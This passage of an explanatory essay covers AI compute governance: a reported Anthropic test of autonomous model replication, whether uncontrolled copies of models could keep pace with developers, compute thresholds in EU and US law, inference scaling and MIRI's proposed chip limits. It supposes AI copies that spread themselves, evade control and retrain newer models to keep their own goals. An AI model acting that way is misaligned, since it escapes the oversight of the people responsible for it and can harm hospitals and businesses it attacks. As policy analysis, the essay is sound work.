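GLM-5.2, the model that succeeded, is far too large for a gaming card. The test therefore shows a model that needs a server spreading a smaller one that doesn't, not a small model spreading by itself. If only the large model can do the difficult work, the population of copies still depends on server-class hardware, however many small devices it includes.

Anthropic expects this to change quickly. It says small models could become capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. But past improvement on separate tasks may be a poor guide to when a model can do all of them in sequence, and the real devices would be harder to access than Anthropic's test network. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst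 at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

Sceptics also argue that models are too large to move efficiently and would have difficulty getting enough computing power. The first objection is weaker for small models. At 100 megabits per second, Qwen3.8 27B takes about 20 minutes to download, while K2.6 takes 13 hours. Computing power is a more serious obstacle, because cheap devices are slow and the models that fit on a single good graphics card are weaker.

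### Would uncontrolled copies fall behind?

Even a large population of uncontrolled copies would have far less computing power than a leading developer. With $100 million a year, the copies could rent at most about 5,700 H100s at Erdil's price, about a 190th of what OpenAI had in 2025. Developers could use their advantage to train better models and find ways to defend against the older ones. The copies would need to improve as fast as the developers' models just to keep their position.

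The copies could afford to train a model, but probably not a leading one. Training a model with K2.6's 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about four times as much arithmetic as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. At the speed Meta achieved, that is 5.2 million H100-hours, or about $10 million. In Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs account for 10% to 23% of a company's spending on R&D computing, so the model's whole development might cost $45 to $110 million. The copies could spend their entire yearly budget on one model no better than those anyone can already download. Anthropic spent about a hundred times that budget on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Training would also be difficult to spread over scattered machines, because they would have to exchange corrections to the weights repeatedly.

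Having much less computing power doesn't always mean being far behind, though. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but China's best models trail by only about six and a half months. The comparison is loose because Chinese companies employ many of the world's best researchers and train their models in proper data centres, and because a gap of 190 times is much larger than one of 16.

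The copies may not need to train anything, either, because whoever or whatever runs them could switch to a better open-weight model whenever one is released. As long as companies keep publishing strong models, copies on rented servers could stay within several months of the best closed models, and copies on single gaming cards within about a year.

Switching to a newer model would be a problem for an AI pursuing its own goals, because the new model might not share them. A criminal who only wanted the work done wouldn't have this problem, but the AI would have to retrain the new model to pursue the same goals, or keep running its old weights and fall further behind.

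Some harms also require only a fixed level of ability. A model that can hack a hospital that runs outdated software can keep doing so until the hospital updates that software, even if newer models are far more capable. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developing a system with a given ability gets cheaper over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every such system has safeguards.

How much harm outdated copies can do therefore depends on whether their targets keep up with the best defences. A large bank that uses the newest models to find its own weaknesses might become safer from an old model every year, but a small business that does nothing would not. The argument from limited computing power is much stronger for attempts to take control of a country or defeat a modern army, because the copies would face some of the best-equipped opponents in the world.

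The argument also assumes that developers keep improving their models. If governments or companies paused development because the newest systems seemed dangerous, uncontrolled copies could catch up, or could make a pause less attractive. Governments able to enforce a pause could presumably also restrict access to large servers, which would limit copies of models like K2.6. Limiting a model that runs on gaming cards people already own would be much harder.

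## Legal thresholds and proposed limits on chips

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States place extra duties on developers of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. They don't limit how many chips anyone may own, but some researchers want governments to supervise everyone who owns more than a certain number. A training threshold works only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do when people run it, and a chip limit works only if dangerous systems need many chips.

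### Where the legal lines are

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model above it has "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in the category of those with systemic risk. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or influential. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to define which models count as general-purpose, and it carries lighter duties. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the higher threshold as "currently under review".

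California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including any later fine-tuning. New York has passed a law with the same figure. President Biden had used the figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

By 2025, about 30 models had crossed the European line, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that campaigns against building AI far more capable than people.) The rule of 6ND gives the number of training tokens at which a model of a given size would reach each line:

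| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Llama 3 8B) | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
| 27 billion (Qwen3.8 27B) | 62 trillion | 620 trillion |
| 32 billion (Kimi K2.6) | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3.1) | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |

The thresholds measure the computation used to train a model and have little to do with the hardware it runs on. A developer could use 60 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, to train a model small enough to run on a gaming card and stay below even the European threshold.

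Small models often owe much of their ability to larger ones, though, and the European rules account for this. The Act's introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. On a broad reading, the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the largest Llama 3.1 model would use to teach an 8-billion-parameter student would put the student above the threshold, although the student's own training takes less than a tenth of that limit. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's compute in determining whether a distilled or quantised version is a general-purpose model. A developer that distils a competitor's model through a paid service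 may not know how much compute to count, and a regulator may never find out about the distillation.

### Why regulators count training compute

A law would ideally apply to models with dangerous abilities, however they were trained, but developers can measure those abilities only once a model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI's technical governance team, gives this as the main reason for setting thresholds by training compute, measured in FLOP, instead. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, so they are unlikely to exceed a threshold by accident. Training compute also rises roughly with ability and cost, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

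A compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability over time, because better data and algorithms get more out of each operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP after three years could do what would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the Commission would have to lower it every year. It can do this without a new law, but the rules would then cover many more developers.

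*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, calls compute thresholds imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models for closer examination. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), specialists generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes but disagreed about the role of training compute.

### How longer answers get around a threshold

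The European and Californian counts both leave out the computation used to produce answers for users. A developer can therefore train a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference in capability by letting it reason for longer.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how many more tokens models trained with less compute need to reach the same test score. He did the study as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance team, and its conclusions are his own. He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote during a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens for the whole test, and those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million. If those totals cover one pass through the test's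 198 questions, that is about 560 tokens per question for the first group and 8,100 for the second.

A tenfold saving in training therefore took 14 times as many generated tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match his own token counts.) The increase in computation may be smaller. If both groups of models had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, each token from the smaller models would take about a third as much computation, so 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much.

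On this test, then, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP distinguishes a model from one trained with a tenth as much compute only if both write answers of similar length. But longer answers can substitute for training only up to a point. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens. The limit also depends on the task. He compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a ninth as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained at least as much as the larger on a test of customer-service tasks.

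Villalobos and Atkinson had expected such differences. They thought extra inference could make up for about a tenfold difference in training compute on most language tasks, and about a hundredfold difference when a task breaks into smaller steps. Extra inference helps much less when the model lacks a particular fact or skill, such as knowing which words rhyme. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't cover repeated attempts with automatic checking, where the savings are largest.

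His data have other weaknesses. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most closed models, and the two groups of models may differ in age and training methods. He also found that newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off, so a limit measured in 2026 may soon be out of date.

The model a company sells may also be weaker than the one it uses itself. A company with millions of customers has to keep answers short and cheap, while its own researchers can spend a hundred times as much on a few important questions. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that safety testers do the same, to see what customers will be able to do later.

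### Ord's case that inference scaling changes governance

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord considers what would happen if developers stopped making training runs much larger and improved their models mainly by using more computation on each answer. Some of the effects would make AI easier to control and others would make it harder.

If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the developer's chips can at first handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems with human-level ability might also cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and political leaders time to study them.

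If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a hundredfold price increase would be cancelled out in two to three years.

Ord also expects stolen weights to be worth less, because the thief would have to pay for all the inference. A server with eight H100s produces about 385 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 when each copy holds a long text. If a problem took 57 million tokens, as an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle did for o3 at its high setting, the server would need about 41 hours to solve it, at a rent of roughly $660 to $1,300. A small criminal group couldn't do much with a model that needed this much inference, but a government with its own data centre could.

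A thief who has stolen a model benefits from cheaper chips and better software as much as anyone else, but not from savings that come from newer models, unless the thief steals those too. Users of open-weight models benefit from every kind of saving, because anyone can download the newer ones. Ord's similar argument that open weights would become less important is therefore weaker. It also fits poorly with what has happened since, because by 2026 a single gaming card could run models that had been at the frontier about a year before.

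For training thresholds, falling costs make the problem worse. Ord estimates that multiplying inference by ten is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

- effective training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the American threshold. Ruiloba Portilla's data support the rule, but only over a tenfold difference in training. He also found that the gains level off, which makes a jump of several hundredfold unlikely on most tasks. Ord himself pointed out that many methods level off, although developers were quickly finding ways to use more inference. Over a tenfold difference, the obstacle is mostly money. At the same 5- to 10-fold annual fall in costs, generating 14 times as many tokens costs no more after one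 to two years than the original number did at the start.

A threshold that included inference would be hard to apply because it would depend on how each customer uses the model. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. He admits this makes the rule more complicated and less clear. The lower threshold would also cover most leading models, since nearly all of them now reason this way.

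Developers may also use long answers to train the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by searching through thousands of possible moves, then training its network to predict the result without searching. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger. After 40 days, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A language model that improved in the same way would keep much of the benefit of long reasoning while giving short answers.

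The European count includes synthetic data, so this kind of training would add to a model's total. But Ord notes that the Act requires oversight only once a company deploys the model, so a company could go through many rounds before outsiders learned of it. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist because inference is getting much cheaper, but he can't tell from his data whether any company is running one.

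### The proposed limits on chips

MIRI's technical governance team wants a worldwide halt to work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would restrict training and limit each cluster of chips outside supervised facilities to the computing power of 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the team compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

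The two kinds of limit work together, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large training run:

| Rule in the draft agreement | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need approval and monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | 7 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| Ban on training new models above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 730 days |

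These times assume that the chips reach their full 16-bit speed, or half their 8-bit speed. At 30% of the 16-bit speed, the last of them would be almost seven years. To stop people splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work on the same task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, suggested a lower limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, they propose that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They don't claim to know where the danger begins, and argue that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high could kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with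 Annotations*, also on the website, sets the limit at 16 and describes this as probably still safe for some time.

### What still runs under the limits

At 4 bits per parameter, eight H100s can hold at most about 1.3 trillion parameters and sixteen can hold 2.6 trillion. But MIRI's draft counts chips by their arithmetic speed, not by their memory. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. If a workstation with 512 GB does 30 trillion FLOP/s, it counts as only 3% of an H100:

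| Hardware | Counts as | Memory | Largest open model it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 H100s | 640 GB | Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) |
| 16 H100s | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) |
| 16 H200s | 16 H100s | 2,256 GB | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
| 3 workstations | 0.1 of an H100 | 1,536 GB | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |

Someone could keep more than 500 of these workstations in one building without reaching the limit of 16. Scher and colleagues chose arithmetic speed because it matters most for training, but inference depends much more on memory and bandwidth.

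Doubling the proposed limit from eight H100s to sixteen would allow nearly 14 times as many copies of K2.6 and almost five times the total output. Eight H100s can run 11 copies that each hold a 128,000-token text. Sixteen have 690 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 150 such copies, though each would write about 12 tokens per second instead of 35.

MIRI's draft aims to stop anyone from training more dangerous models, but it lets people go on using existing ones, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures. Keep the Future Human, a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, calls for international standards for both training and running AI above a certain amount of computation.

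Inspectors at a large facility would still have to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The treaty draft on the book's website would let them restrict the speed of the links between chips. Small models can run without such links, but a model too large for one server needs them for inference too, so the restriction would slow some permitted uses.

Small clusters are even harder to supervise. MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. A group that hid one and broke the rules would still need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI hopes somebody would notice in that time.

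### If a gaming computer is enough

Steven Byrnes argues that limits on chips can't work if a gaming computer can run an AGI, and he gives a 75% chance that one with an RTX 4090 could. MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as fast as most consumer hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s would allow anyone to own 48 to 160 consumer computers. A limit low enough to prevent someone from running one copy of an AGI would have to cover machines that millions of people already have at home.

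The training limits might fail too. By Byrnes's figures, 20 years of human learning takes at most 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of the amount MIRI would ban and less than 1% of the European threshold. Sixteen H100s at full speed could do that much arithmetic in 46 days. MIRI's draft would require approval for such a run, but it would rely on the people doing the run to report it.

Scher and colleagues largely agree. They write that the agreement they propose would fail if a kind of AI that needs much less computation succeeded, and they expect trouble even without one. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold a year, what takes 16 H100s today would fit on a single consumer computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. A single discovery could shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal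 to about two years' progress. They don't know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

They would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. The agreement would ban or supervise work on more efficient training and allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. The treaty draft on the book's website specifically restricts research into training on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track. This seems optimistic if the missing idea is as simple as Byrnes suspects, because someone outside that group might find it with a few ordinary computers.

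Chip limits could still do some good if a gaming computer can run an AGI but not train one. Llama 3 8B runs on a gaming card, but training it on 16 H100s would take more than nine years. If AGI is similar, most people couldn't train one themselves. They would have to wait for someone with a large cluster to release the weights or fail to protect them, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well a few large organisations are supervised.

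The limits might also allow time to improve defences against cyberattacks or to agree on stronger rules, and three or four years could be enough for either. But Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades, and by their figures a chip limit without the research restrictions would fail long before that.

Another reply is that companies and governments with large data centres would keep more capable systems than anyone could run at home, and could use them for defence. But under MIRI's agreement they couldn't train better ones, so their lead would shrink if people outside the agreement kept finding better algorithms.

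### Export controls

An export control that keeps a chip out of a country prevents both training and inference on it there, but in practice, controls based on arithmetic speed have restricted training more. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American limits of this kind. The H20 does about a seventh as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, but it has more memory (96 GB) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second), which makes it the better chip for a user who asks short questions. Eight H20s can hold Kimi K2.6 and leave 178 GB for conversations, over three times what eight H100s would leave.

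In April 2025, the American government began to require a licence to export the H20 and other chips with similar memory bandwidth, which extended the controls to hardware used for inference. It changed its policy on the H20 again within months. Even strict chip controls don't stop people in the restricted country from downloading open weights or renting computers elsewhere. The controls mainly limit how many copies of a model people can run in their own country, so they have little effect on someone who needs only one.
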